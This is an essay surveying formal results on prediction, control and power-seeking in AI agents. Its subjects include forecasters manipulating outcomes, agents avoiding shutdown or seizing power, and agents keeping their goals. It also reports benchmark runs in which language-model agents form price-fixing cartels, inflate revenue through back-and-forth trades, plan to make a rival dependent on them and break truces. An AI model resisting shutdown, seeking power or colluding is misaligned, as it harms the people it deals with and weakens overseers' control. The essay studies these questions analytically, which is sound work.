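Hospitals could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each treatment, and choose the treatment with the lower predicted chance of death. But the program can then lead the hospital to avoid a treatment by giving a false forecast for it. Suppose it correctly predicts a 90% chance of death without extra care but predicts 95% with it, when the true chance is 20%. The hospital withholds the care and can check only the correct forecast. The program's expected error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If both forecasts had been accurate, the hospital would have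 given the care, and the program's expected error would have been 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, because it is harder to predict who will die when 20% do than when 90% do.

An ordinary predictor trained on old records may have no such tendency, because its forecasts can't change the past. Hudson lists several ways it could acquire one, such as choosing its forecasts by searching for those with the best expected score. Another route comes from work on *hidden incentives*, a term David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike used in 2020 when discussing systems that change the data they will later receive. Suppose a company runs ten versions of its lunch forecaster, and each month copies the most accurate and deletes the least accurate. A version that happens to make customers' choices more uniform will spread, even though nobody designed it to influence them.

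Hudson's solution is to use two predictors and score each by how much more accurate it is than the other. Suppose both lie that patients given extra care have a 95% chance of dying, when the true chance is 20%. The hospital withholds the care, both are equally accurate about what follows, and both score zero. But either could do better by telling the truth. If one predicts 20%, and the hospital acts on the more favorable forecast for each treatment, the patients get the care. The honest predictor's expected error is then 0.16 and the other's is about 0.72, so the honest one scores about 0.56 and the other about −0.56. Neither predictor gains from making the patients more predictable, because that would help the other just as much.

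Hudson proves that with this kind of scoring and a suitable rule for choosing between actions, the decision maker chooses the best action. No other scoring rule that treats all outcomes and actions alike achieves this, so predictors are unlikely to become honest by accident. The proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities, which is far from deep uncertainty. Hudson also trained models in a small simulated environment, where those scored the usual way became better at predicting the results of the actions that were taken, but worse at predicting overall. Competitive scoring prevented this and reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

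A predictor's incentive to steer gives it a reason to want control only over what it has to predict, and only if its goal is more accurate forecasts. A farmer who wants a good harvest, for example, wouldn't flood the field every year just to make the yield predictable.

### Avoiding surprise and keeping influence

Some agents are rewarded for predictability itself. Glen Berseth and colleagues introduced one method for training them, SMiRL, in 2019. The agent keeps a running estimate of how often it meets each kind of situation, and it earns more reward for situations that are likely under this estimate. Without any reward for winning, such agents learned to play Tetris, because keeping the board nearly empty avoids the unfamiliar positions that arise as pieces pile up. They also learned to keep a simulated human figure from falling over.

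These agents took control because their environments would otherwise have disrupted them. In a stable environment, the same agent could minimize surprise by doing nothing. An agent that minimizes surprise therefore has a reason to stabilize its surroundings, but no general reason to gain more influence than it needs to do so. In 2024, Berseth and other colleagues built an agent that can switch between seeking surprise and avoiding it, depending on which it can do more effectively.

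*Empowerment* is a measure of influence that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions A can carry about a later state S. For any way of choosing actions, this information is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

and empowerment is its value when the agent chooses in the way that makes it largest. The first term measures how varied the later states are. The second measures how uncertain the later state remains once we know what the agent did. An agent has high empowerment if it can bring about many different states and each action has a predictable result.

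Suppose a lever opens a gate in one position and shuts it in the other. If the lever always works, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If the gate does the opposite 10% of the time, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits, and if it does so half the time, the agent has none. Noise reduces empowerment because it makes the results of actions less predictable. But predictability isn't enough, since a gate that has rusted shut is perfectly predictable and gives the agent no empowerment.

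On this measure, control already includes a kind of prediction, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two an agent should have. But the measure depends on how the lever works, not on what the agent knows about it. A lever that always works provides 1 bit of empowerment even to someone who doesn't know which position opens the gate. That person has to pull it and watch what happens before they can use it to get a particular result, which is the simplest case of dual control.

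Minimizing surprise and maximizing empowerment also give agents different reasons to reduce noise. An agent that minimizes surprise wants few possible futures, so welding the gate shut might be enough, while an agent that maximizes empowerment would repair the lever to keep both positions available.

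## What the formal results on instrumental convergence show

Agents built to minimize surprise or maximize empowerment seek control because their designers gave them that goal, but the instrumental convergence thesis concerns agents with almost any goal. In its best-known statement, *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some things would improve an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he lists are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Later writers often treat all of these as forms of power.

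Several researchers have since tried to prove versions of the thesis. Their theorems concern what an agent will probably do when we don't know what it wants. The agent itself knows what it wants and can assign a probability to every result of every action, so the theorems can't show by themselves that deep uncertainty leads agents to seek power. To find out whether it does, we need to see what the theorems prove and then examine what changes when the agent can't assign those probabilities.

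### Useful things and things worth pursuing

Bostrom's statement combines two claims that Gallow separates in *Instrumental Divergence*. The first is that power would be useful to most agents if they had it, and the second is that most agents would be rational to pursue it. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him with his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. Thorstad (2026) makes the same distinction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and adds that agents usually have several goals at once. Thorstad says that money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

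Bostrom accepts much of this, including that knowledge and technology take effort to acquire, that an agent with good advisers may not need more intelligence of its own, and that an agent may find no resources left if its rivals took them first. But he expects acquiring resources to take far less effort for an agent with advanced technology. Once it could build space probes that copy themselves, it could collect resources from much of the universe by building just one. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had made exactly 32, as long as it had no better use for its time.

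*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives an early mathematical model of this reasoning. Its agent acts in a universe of separate regions and can use resources from one region in another. Some ways of collecting resources eventually replace the resources they use, as solar panels generate the energy that went into making them. The agent loses nothing by collecting resources this way, and it gains if its best plan elsewhere needs them. It therefore has no reason to leave a region alone unless it cares about the region itself, and it trades with others only while trade brings in more than force would. Much of this follows from the assumption that resources only add to what an agent can do, but in practice an agent that takes too much may provoke others to resist.

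### Why most goals favor keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved results that don't depend on resources. Their agent moves between a finite number of states. Each state has a reward, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent always acts in the best possible way for its rewards. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

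POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from s onward, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's patience, since a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front converts a total into an average per step. Power is therefore how well an agent could do from s, averaged over many possible goals.

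Suppose a robot can shut down permanently or walk into a hallway. From the hallway it can enter any of three rooms and stay there. We draw the reward for each state at random between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because a single draw averages 1/2. The hallway has a power of 3/4, because the best of three draws averages 3/4. The shutdown state and the three rooms are equally likely to have the highest reward, so a very patient robot will avoid shutdown three times in four. A robot that cares only about its next step would compare the shutdown state with the hallway and choose each half the time.

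Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, so they don't need to assume that rewards are random. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the shutdown state and the three rooms. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and a room does in the other 18. Their general theorem compares two actions, where the options that follow one include a copy of the options that follow the other, with the states relabeled. Under suitable conditions, at least as many shufflings favor the action with more options as favor the other, however patient the agent is. A related result for very patient agents covers shutdown in many environments. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of situations. Most reward functions would therefore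 favor staying alive, even ones unrelated to the game's score.

Sometimes, though, the option with less power is better for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second route is best for two-thirds of reward functions. The same numbers fit a traveler who can take a long road to any of three towns or a short road to two of them. The long road offers more choice, but two times in three the short road also leads to the traveler's favorite town and gets there sooner.

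The theorems also assume that the agent knows how its actions affect the world. Suppose a machine has more buttons than anyone could try. In one room, half of the buttons give one prize and the other half give another. A second room has three prizes, but two of them each require one particular button. The second room offers more power under the formal definition, but an agent that hasn't found the two special buttons can get only one prize there, compared with two in the first room. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring such an agent's power by the best plans it knows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that presses buttons at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it knows how to get everything except the two difficult prizes, and to 5/6 once it can get all five. This increase comes purely from learning, and until the agent has learned enough, it does better with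 fewer options that it understands.

### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks the same question without assuming that agents collect rewards at every step. His agent follows a tree of choices and chance events to one final outcome. Each plan gives the agent a *lottery*, meaning a probability for every outcome, and the agent has more power in a position where it can choose from a wider set of lotteries. Tarsney assumes only three things about the agent's goals: we have no reason to expect it to prefer one outcome to another, we can't rule out any range of preferences, and it isn't indifferent to everything.

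Suppose an agent can currently accept only a 1/3 chance of each of three outcomes, A, B and C. A new position would also let it choose a lottery with a 1/2 chance of A and a 1/4 chance each of B and C. This is power by *inclusion*, because the agent gains a lottery and loses none. Agents that rate A above the average of B and C benefit from the new lottery and the rest can ignore it, so a random agent is more likely than not to choose the new position.

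Now suppose the agent can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2. The old lottery then lies in the interior of the new set, so every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes gains, and a random agent is practically certain to choose this position. It will also take risks to get there. An agent that values A at 1 and the other outcomes at 0 would go from an expected utility of 1/3 to 1/2, so it would accept up to a 1/3 risk of ending up with B or C instead.

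Gallow had warned that such claims can be trivial. If "power" means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, then it is useful only in the sense that anything free that might serve some goal is useful, even birthday candles. Tarsney accepts that his first results are simple, but replies that they also show that agents may give something up to gain power, and that they cover several items on Bostrom's list. For example, an agent that survives can usually produce the same outcome as its death would have by doing nothing, so survival adds options without removing any, at least approximately.

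Few real choices are like this, because most actions make some things possible and others impossible. The levee guarantees the farmer 68, but a farmer who has paid for it can no longer earn 100 in a dry year, so neither building it nor leaving the field undefended offers every lottery that the other does. Building the levee is clearly a form of control, but it doesn't count as a gain in power by inclusion.

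Tarsney tries to extend his ranking by comparing only the shapes of the sets, ignoring which outcomes an agent can influence. This helps in some cases, but he proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get an equal chance of the other three. In another, it can give any one outcome a 1/2 chance and each of the others a 1/6 chance.

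| What the agent likes | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that finds all but one outcome acceptable wants to prevent the bad one, while an agent that accepts only one outcome wants to make it more likely. We can't say which position most agents would choose unless we know which kind of agent is more common.

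This problem largely disappears for an agent that might gain nearly absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent would prefer such power to almost any other position. He concludes that the thesis would help us predict the behavior of an AI agent with a good chance of gaining such power, but may help little with an agent that has strong rivals, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

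### Leaving less to chance

Gallow reaches a more skeptical conclusion, partly because he compares individual plans. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random, so that each complete way the world might go gets an independent value. This alone lets us say something about how certain she would want the results of her actions to be.

To measure this, Gallow uses the *magnitude* of an act's probabilities,

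‖P‖ = √(Σ p²),

where the sum is over everything the act might lead to. A sure outcome has a magnitude of 1. An even split between two outcomes has a magnitude of √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, and four equal chances have a magnitude of √(4 × 0.0625) = 0.5. The lower the magnitude, the more the act leaves to chance.

According to Gallow's Proposition 4, if Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, she becomes more likely to choose an act as its magnitude rises. This is because averages are less extreme than single draws. A sure outcome may be wonderful or terrible for Sia, while an act with four possible outcomes will probably mix good with bad and come out near the middle. The sure outcome is therefore more likely to be her best option, and also more likely to be her worst.

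The effect is small. If Sia has to choose between three acts with magnitudes of 1, 0.71 and 0.5, she picks them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time, the same percentages Gallow gives in his own illustration. With only two acts, the bias vanishes. Both have the same expected value from our point of view, and the difference between their values is as likely to be positive as negative, so Sia picks each half the time (his Proposition 3). Gallow also proves that with three acts she has at least a 25% chance of choosing any one of them, so none can have more than a 50% chance. This minimum falls as the number of acts grows, so the bias could be larger.

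Gallow finds two further biases in decisions with several stages. Sia tends to choose actions that give her more choices later, for much the same reason that the robot prefers the hallway. She also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to get the first prize. Keeping them lets her choose the better of two possible worlds, while changing them leads to a third. If the values of all three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

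In "Instrumental Divergence," J. Dmitri Gallow argues that Sia, an intelligent agent with randomly chosen desires, would be biased toward actions that leave less to chance and give her more choices later. He denies that this amounts to seeking power. Making herself smarter may leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what her smarter self will do. Getting rid of humanity might make the distant future more predictable, but the plan's success would depend on how people fought back. It might also leave her with fewer choices, since other agents constantly give her things to decide. Even a bias toward more choices can put her life at risk. If Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives, she is likely to play, because roulette leads to more possible choices. Sia can also be more likely to take one action than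 any alternative and still be unlikely to take it, just as people asked for a number up to a billion may favor round ones even though few will say exactly 500,000,000.

Critics object that comparing plans two at a time misses the point of instrumental convergence. Suppose Sia can reach any of 10 outcomes with her present tools, or improve her tools first and reach any of 90 others. Any one plan that improves her tools is as likely to be better as worse than any one plan that doesn't. But the best of the 100 outcomes is among the 90 nine times in ten, so she will usually improve her tools first. Gallow replies that Sia is biased towards better tools because more plans use them, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which would bias her against them. He doesn't know which bias would be stronger. The objection seems right whenever Sia knows what the tools will do, and his reply becomes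 stronger the less she knows.

Another objection is that real desires aren't independent. Someone who likes a world with a thousand paperclips will probably like a world with a thousand and one. If similar worlds have similar values, only large changes can make much difference to how satisfied Sia is. That would give her a reason to want the ability to make large changes, which looks more like power.

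### What survives without probabilities

None of these works covers agents with imprecise credences, so we have to derive the consequences from their definitions rather than cite a published proof.

Extra options never hurt a maxmin agent that chooses a whole plan at the start and keeps to it, because adding a plan to its list can't lower the worst-case value of the best one. Tarsney's stronger result, that every agent gains, also requires the new powers to help under every probability the agent takes seriously. A maxmin agent would give up nothing to gain a power that might backfire, just as the maxmin farmer left the sluice gate shut once opening it might drain the field.

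A maxmin agent that reconsiders its plan along the way doesn't have the same protection. It may pay to have an option removed, as in the example with amber, blue and green balls.

The same division applies to information. Tarsney argues that free information can't reduce an agent's power, because the agent can always act as it would have without it. He notes that this is closely related to Good's theorem, which still holds for a maxmin agent that keeps to its plan. A maxmin agent that reconsiders, however, may give something up to avoid news that would widen its credences. Under Bradley and Steele's more permissive rule, agents may always accept free information but don't have to. The claim that almost all agents seek information is therefore weaker under deep uncertainty.

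Even an agent with precise probabilities can prefer not to learn something if others can predict what it will do. Bostrom notes that the usual proof of the value of information assumes that agents aren't transparent to each other. In an example from Gallow, Sia wants only paperclips and will soon have a chance to give us one. Yesterday we predicted whether she would, and gave her 100 paperclips if we predicted that she would. Our predictions are never wrong, and Sia treats her own choices as evidence about what we predicted. If we tell her the prediction, she has no reason to give up a paperclip, so we will have foreseen this and given her nothing. She would therefore give us 90 paperclips not to tell her. She then hands over one more and finishes with 9. If she could stick to a plan of handing one over, she would finish with 99.

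Gallow's magnitude has no single value when the probabilities are unknown. If an act leads to B or C and the agent can't rule out any probability for either, the magnitude might be anything from 0.71 to 1. But we can still work out how often an agent with randomly drawn desires would choose a certain outcome, A, over that act. Under maxmin, the act is worth only as much as the worse of B and C, so the agent chooses A unless A is the worst of the three. It therefore chooses A two times in three. With known probabilities it would do so half the time, so deep uncertainty biases maxmin agents toward sure outcomes even when they have only two options.

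Whether this bias favors power depends on what the sure outcome is. Suppose the robot from the earlier example can still shut down, but if it doesn't, it may not be able to choose which of the three rooms it ends up in.

| What the robot knows about the rooms | How often it avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| It can choose any room | 75% |
| Each room has a known 1/3 chance | 50% |
| The chances are unknown, and it minimizes its largest regret | 50% |
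| The chances are unknown, and it follows maxmin | 25% |

In the last case, staying on is worth only as much as the worst room, so the robot shuts down unless shutdown is the worst of all four states. Deep uncertainty has reversed the usual result. A maxmin robot usually prefers to be switched off when it can't influence what happens next and doesn't know how likely each result is.

The reversal depends on the robot knowing what shutdown leads to. If the robot cares about what people will do once it is off, it may be just as uncertain about the results of shutting down as about the results of staying on. The reversal also depends on the choice being final. A robot that can stay on for now and still shut down later loses nothing by waiting, as long as it keeps to its plans.

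### From seeking power to catastrophe

Even if most agents would seek some power, they might not seek enough to be dangerous. Most people want to be paid, but fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue goals to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He calls this claim *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, and he thinks the theorems of Turner and colleagues come nowhere near proving it. An agent may resist shutdown without wanting to control anyone, and an agent well placed to achieve its goals may have a benign goal, such as saving whales.

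The best reply to this part of Thorstad's argument is that people have values that hold them back, and an artificial agent may not. An agent that cared only about its own task would need only a small benefit to have reason to take over, provided that doing so took few resources and was safe. Thorstad doubts that such narrow agents are likely. He accepts that training can go wrong, as when researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys and it learned to collect keys instead. But he thinks that systems trained on most of human knowledge are much less prone to such dramatic errors. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is fairly weak evidence about what a system would do in a long task with a great deal at stake, and Thorstad acknowledges that a system hoping to disempower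 people would be unlikely to tell us its plans.

He also argues that the counting behind the theorems proves too much. Suppose we add *Dreamland* to the robot's world, a network of states that it can move around in forever but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 96 states, there are 100 final states in all, including the three rooms and shutdown, and the best one is in Dreamland 96% of the time. If the theorems show that most agents avoid shutdown, they must also show that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, in which case we could remove the danger by building one. Replying that a clever agent would see that all the dreams are much alike means giving up the counting of states that the argument about shutdown relied on.

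The Dreamland example shows that the results depend on how we divide the world into states. The larger set of states matters only if the agent cares about the differences between them. But a defender of the theorems can argue that the three rooms stand for differences many agents would care about, such as whether a factory or a forest covers the land, while few goals depend on which sheep comes next. This argument replaces pure counting with an assumption about which goals are common. The trap would also work less well if the robot could enter Dreamland whenever it liked, since by staying outside it would keep Dreamland's options as well as those outside.

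Thorstad's third objection is that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its rewards. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way, and adding blackmail and murder to his options would not make him more likely to commit any of these crimes. An AI system's goals likewise come from its training, not from a random draw. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by pointing out that designers usually try to specify good rewards. Tarsney's results describe what to expect if we know nothing about an agent's goals, and evidence about its training should change those expectations. He does not claim that the goals of real AI agents will be random.

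Tarsney adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, and that it would be most useful to know whether an agent would seek power even when it was likely to fail and failure would have serious consequences for it. That depends on how well the agent expects to do without seeking power. Suppose success would guarantee an agent everything it wants and failure would leave it with nothing. An agent that already has a 95% chance of getting what it wants should accept at most a 5% risk of failure, while one with a 20% chance should accept up to 80%.

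Deep uncertainty can favor either choice. A maxmin agent that is sure it has a 95% chance of success without seizing power, but thinks an attempt to seize power might fail anywhere from 1% to 50% of the time, would not make the attempt. If it thought human interference could lower its chance without power to 20%, it would make the attempt, because its worst-case chance of success would be 50% with the attempt and 20% without it.

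## Where the comparison between entrepreneurs and artificial agents breaks down

Studies of founders haven't established that uncertainty makes expert entrepreneurs turn to control. Even if it does, this would be evidence about capable AI agents only if they resemble entrepreneurs in the respects that make control a good choice. The usual argument about power-seeking describes a rather different kind of agent.

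| | Expert entrepreneur | Agent in the usual power-seeking argument |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Change as partners join | Stay fixed, and the agent protects them |
| Means of control | Agreements that others can refuse | Whatever works, including force |
| Acceptable loss | What the entrepreneur can spare | Whatever the prize justifies |
| Forecasts | Often poor, so the entrepreneur distrusts them | As good as the agent's world model allows |

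### Goals that change and goals that stay fixed

The chef let her partners and customers turn her planned restaurant into something else. The kind of agent Bostrom describes would seem to resist such changes, because he expects it to protect its final goals.

A chef who drops her plan for a restaurant differs less from an AI agent with fixed goals if her final goal was always to earn a living from cooking. The restaurant was then only a means, and she dropped it for a better one. An AI agent that wanted only paperclips could likewise agree to make wire for a while if a customer paid well. It would still spend the money on paperclips, because the customer would have changed only its plans. By contrast, an entrepreneur whose partners have changed what she wants will use her growing influence partly for their purposes. Effectual methods could therefore make an agent with fixed goals more powerful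 without making it share anyone else's aims.

Some agents may be unsure what their goals should be. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that this uncertainty would make them more tolerant of others. He starts from results in ethics showing that no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy certain strong intuitions all at once. For example, one intuition might rank A above B, another B above C, and a third C above A. Eckersley suggests that the agent assign a probability to each comparison instead of using a fixed ranking. He proves that if n intuitions form a circle like this, the agent must assign at least one of them a probability of at least 1/n of being wrong, or one in three in this example.

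He then conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will disempower other agents in all or almost all cases, because others will probably use their freedom to work against any very specific objective. He also conjectures that powerful agents that are uncertain of their objectives will do so only if the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He compares the agents that are certain to totalitarian movements, which have often rested on claims of moral certainty.

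The second conjecture seems too strong. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely that it should grow forests or build factories. It will need land either way, so it has much the same reason to take land as an agent that is sure which it should do. Not knowing what one will want can even strengthen the motive, as it did for the dinner guest who paid for a longer menu.

An agent that is unsure which goal is right has a reason to leave people some freedom if it can only learn the answer from their free choices. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, and using all the land for the right one is worth 100, while using it for the wrong one is worth nothing. An agent that takes all the land and guesses can expect 50. If it leaves people 30% of the land and can tell from what they do there which goal is right, it gets 70. But an agent that could take all the land and still learn which goal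 is right would get 100, so it has this reason for tolerance only while it needs people's freedom in order to learn.

An agent might also regard two goals as impossible to compare, in which case it can't simply average them. Eckersley suggests responses such as doing nothing, asking a person or choosing at random, and accepts that none is ideal. His second conjecture is most plausible for an agent that asks a person, though its designers would have to make it do so.

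### Consent, force and resistance

Effectual entrepreneurs gain control through agreements that other people can refuse. An artificial agent strong enough to ignore a refusal might still seek consent, because resistance is hard to predict.

Suppose the farmer's levee always holds against the river but diverts floodwater onto a neighbor's land, and the neighbor might break it open. If r is the chance that the neighbor does so in a flood year, the levee is then worth 100(1 − r) − 32. The hardy crop guarantees 40, so a maxmin farmer builds the levee only if sure that r is at most 0.28. If the neighbor will reliably leave the levee alone in return for 20, the levee guarantees 48 and the farmer builds it.

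Suppose the farmer can pay 5 for guards who will certainly keep the neighbor out. The levee then guarantees 63, and the farmer no longer needs an agreement. But if the guards might fail 20% of the time, the levee is worth only 80 − 37 = 43 in the worst case, and paying the neighbor is better again. Uncertainty about how others will react is therefore a reason to seek their consent, except for an agent that nobody could resist. This reason is stronger when the uncertainty is about people rather than a river, because people can choose their response after seeing what the agent has done.

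Partners may also know things that an agent can't learn by force. If the chef seized the café owner's kitchen, the owner would be unlikely to tell her which offices pay late. An agent that can't list the possible outcomes may value partners who notice what it has missed. This reason to cooperate weakens as the agent becomes able to learn the same things without them.

Consent also protects only the people who give it. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six language-model agents run the farmers, roasters and retailers in a simulated coffee trade for 90 days. When researchers gave agents a revenue target, some pairs of rival firms agreed to sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so both could report more revenue. Both firms consented, but the trades would harm anyone who relied on their accounts.

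Agents can also use voluntary deals to make a partner dependent. The company Andon Labs tests models by having them run simulated vending-machine businesses to make as much money as possible. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer and dictate its prices, by "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." An effectual entrepreneur might offer to supply a rival too, but Sarasvathy's account relies on partners who choose to stay.

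Across 24 further simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The difference fits Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which reported that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than its predecessors. If uncertainty about the market pushed every capable agent toward control over its rivals, we would expect less variation between models facing the same market. The variation suggests that training strongly affects whether an agent seeks this kind of control.

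These attempts at control did not reliably bring better results. Fable 5 finished behind both of its rivals in the head-to-head version of the test. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a later contest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 earned the most in that contest, with an average final balance of $11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for the third competitor, Kimi. Breaking truces may work only until rivals notice, because an agent gains little control from agreements that others expect it to break.

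These simulations are imperfect evidence about real businesses. Andon Labs notes that Fable 5 often excused its behavior on the grounds that the customers weren't real. The simulations also didn't vary how much the agents knew about the market, so they can't show that uncertainty caused the collusion.

The entrepreneurs' limit on losses is also hard to apply to AI agents. An AI agent that followed the affordable-loss rule and counted shutdown as a ruinous loss would avoid risky bids for power, unlike the agents in Tarsney's argument. But the rule caps only the agent's own loss. If the agent could copy itself using few resources and have the copy make the attempt, its possible loss might fall well within the limit, however much the attempt harmed everyone else.

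### Whether AI systems face Knightian uncertainty

Entrepreneurs may turn to control because people are bad at forecasting new markets. AI systems that could forecast those markets well wouldn't have that reason to favor control.

*Are the Futures Computable?* (Townsend, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) argues that there are limits to what computation can predict. It divides Knightian uncertainty into four related problems. The chef, for example, doesn't know everything relevant to her business (*actor ignorance*). Some of what will happen to it isn't yet settled (*practical indeterminism*). People can do things that nobody has done before (*agentic novelty*). She and her rivals also respond to each other's moves (*competitive recursion*). The paper argues that parts of these problems are *computationally irreducible*, which means that no calculation can reach the answer faster than the events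 themselves unfold.

They present the inability to compute the future as a limit on the use of AI in entrepreneurship, but it would make AI agents more like entrepreneurs. A machine with this limit has the same reason as the chef to consider doing without forecasts. Competitive recursion also seems likely to remain a problem even with better computers. If the chef's software and every rival's software predict a shortage of cold noodles next week, all the cooks will make noodles and there will be no shortage.

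In *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty* (2024), a reply published before the article reached its printed issue, Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the technology. In the later *Are Language Models Intelligent Enough for Entrepreneurial Work?*, Ramoglou, Shang and colleagues challenge the view that language models can't support an entrepreneur's judgment because they don't really think. They draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein and Alan Turing to put language, rather than hidden thought, at the center of entrepreneurial work. Weiser and von Krogh, in *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, also expect AI to help people who face deep uncertainty, for example by suggesting unusual combinations of ideas and modeling scenarios.

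A different objection is that AI systems lack what an agent needs to shape the world. Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI makes backward-looking predictions from data, while people form theories about causes and then intervene to produce new data. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight, which required people to act on a belief that went beyond their evidence. They also note that a child learning language hears about 36.5 million words in five years, while the language models of early 2024 trained on some 13 trillion.

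This shows that people and language models learn differently, but not that a model can't learn to intervene. AI agents in 2026 change prices, run tests and read the results, so they produce new data. AI systems now also produce original research, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they mostly imitate. Felin and Holweg's contrast still fits a model that has only learned to predict text, but it no longer accurately describes what an AI agent can do.

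### What better forecasting would change

The more the farmer's levee costs, the less accurate a forecast has to be to be the better option. An agent that forecasts better than people would therefore choose prediction in some cases where people would choose control. But a capable agent might also build levees so cheaply that even a perfect forecast would be worth less than a levee. Greater ability therefore favors whichever of the two it improves more.

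*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested AI agents in a setting where both control and prediction matter. Each agent ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It could set prices, buy advertising and market research, develop the product and negotiate with large customers. It couldn't see how satisfied customers were or what they would pay, so it had to infer both from sales, cancellations and social media.

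| Manager | Final cash in its best run |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules, with no language model | $15.8 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, the best of the other 13 models | $0.4 million |

The most successful agents relied heavily on prediction. Opus 4.8 looked at which groups of customers had renewed or canceled to estimate future income. In the final weeks, Fable 5 calculated how much cash would remain under several assumptions about lost customers. Chen and colleagues asked agents to forecast their cash four weeks ahead, and in the early weeks these two made much smaller errors than three weaker models. Good forecasts may have helped them succeed, or general ability may explain both their forecasts and their success. An agent's cash also depends on its own spending, so an agent that controls its company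 well can forecast its cash more easily.

Fixed rules beat every agent without using forecasts. They kept prices constant, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. This result is less significant than it may seem, because the researchers chose the rules by trying many versions in the simulator, so most of the forecasting had in effect taken place before the company opened. The agents had to learn about the market as they went.

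Whenever an agent improved its product, a competitor raised customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the total improvement. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Improvements aimed at one group of customers were harder to copy. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development budget on these, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run. An agent that expects resistance may therefore do better by seeking narrow control than by trying to shape the whole market.

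We can't yet assume that AI agents manage companies better than people do. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) had 11 models allocate a simulated company's resources, and the company survived in only 16% of trials. Two human experts with the same tools both kept the company running, and the human score of $152.2 million was nearly double the best model's $78.8 million. That model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 4.9 times as much as a version more than forty times its size, so greater general ability didn't bring success here. The study dates from March, and newer models may do better.

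An agent can accurately forecast the results of its choices and still miss a better option. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models a market in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model. Each agent predicts the results of the options it knows about, chooses the best and learns only from what it tries. The paper proves that the agents' forecasts for the options they choose become nearly perfect, but their beliefs about untried options may stay wrong. Suppose an agent running the chef's business expects catering to earn 60 and teaching to earn 40. Catering does earn 60, so the agent keeps catering and never learns that teaching would have earned 90.

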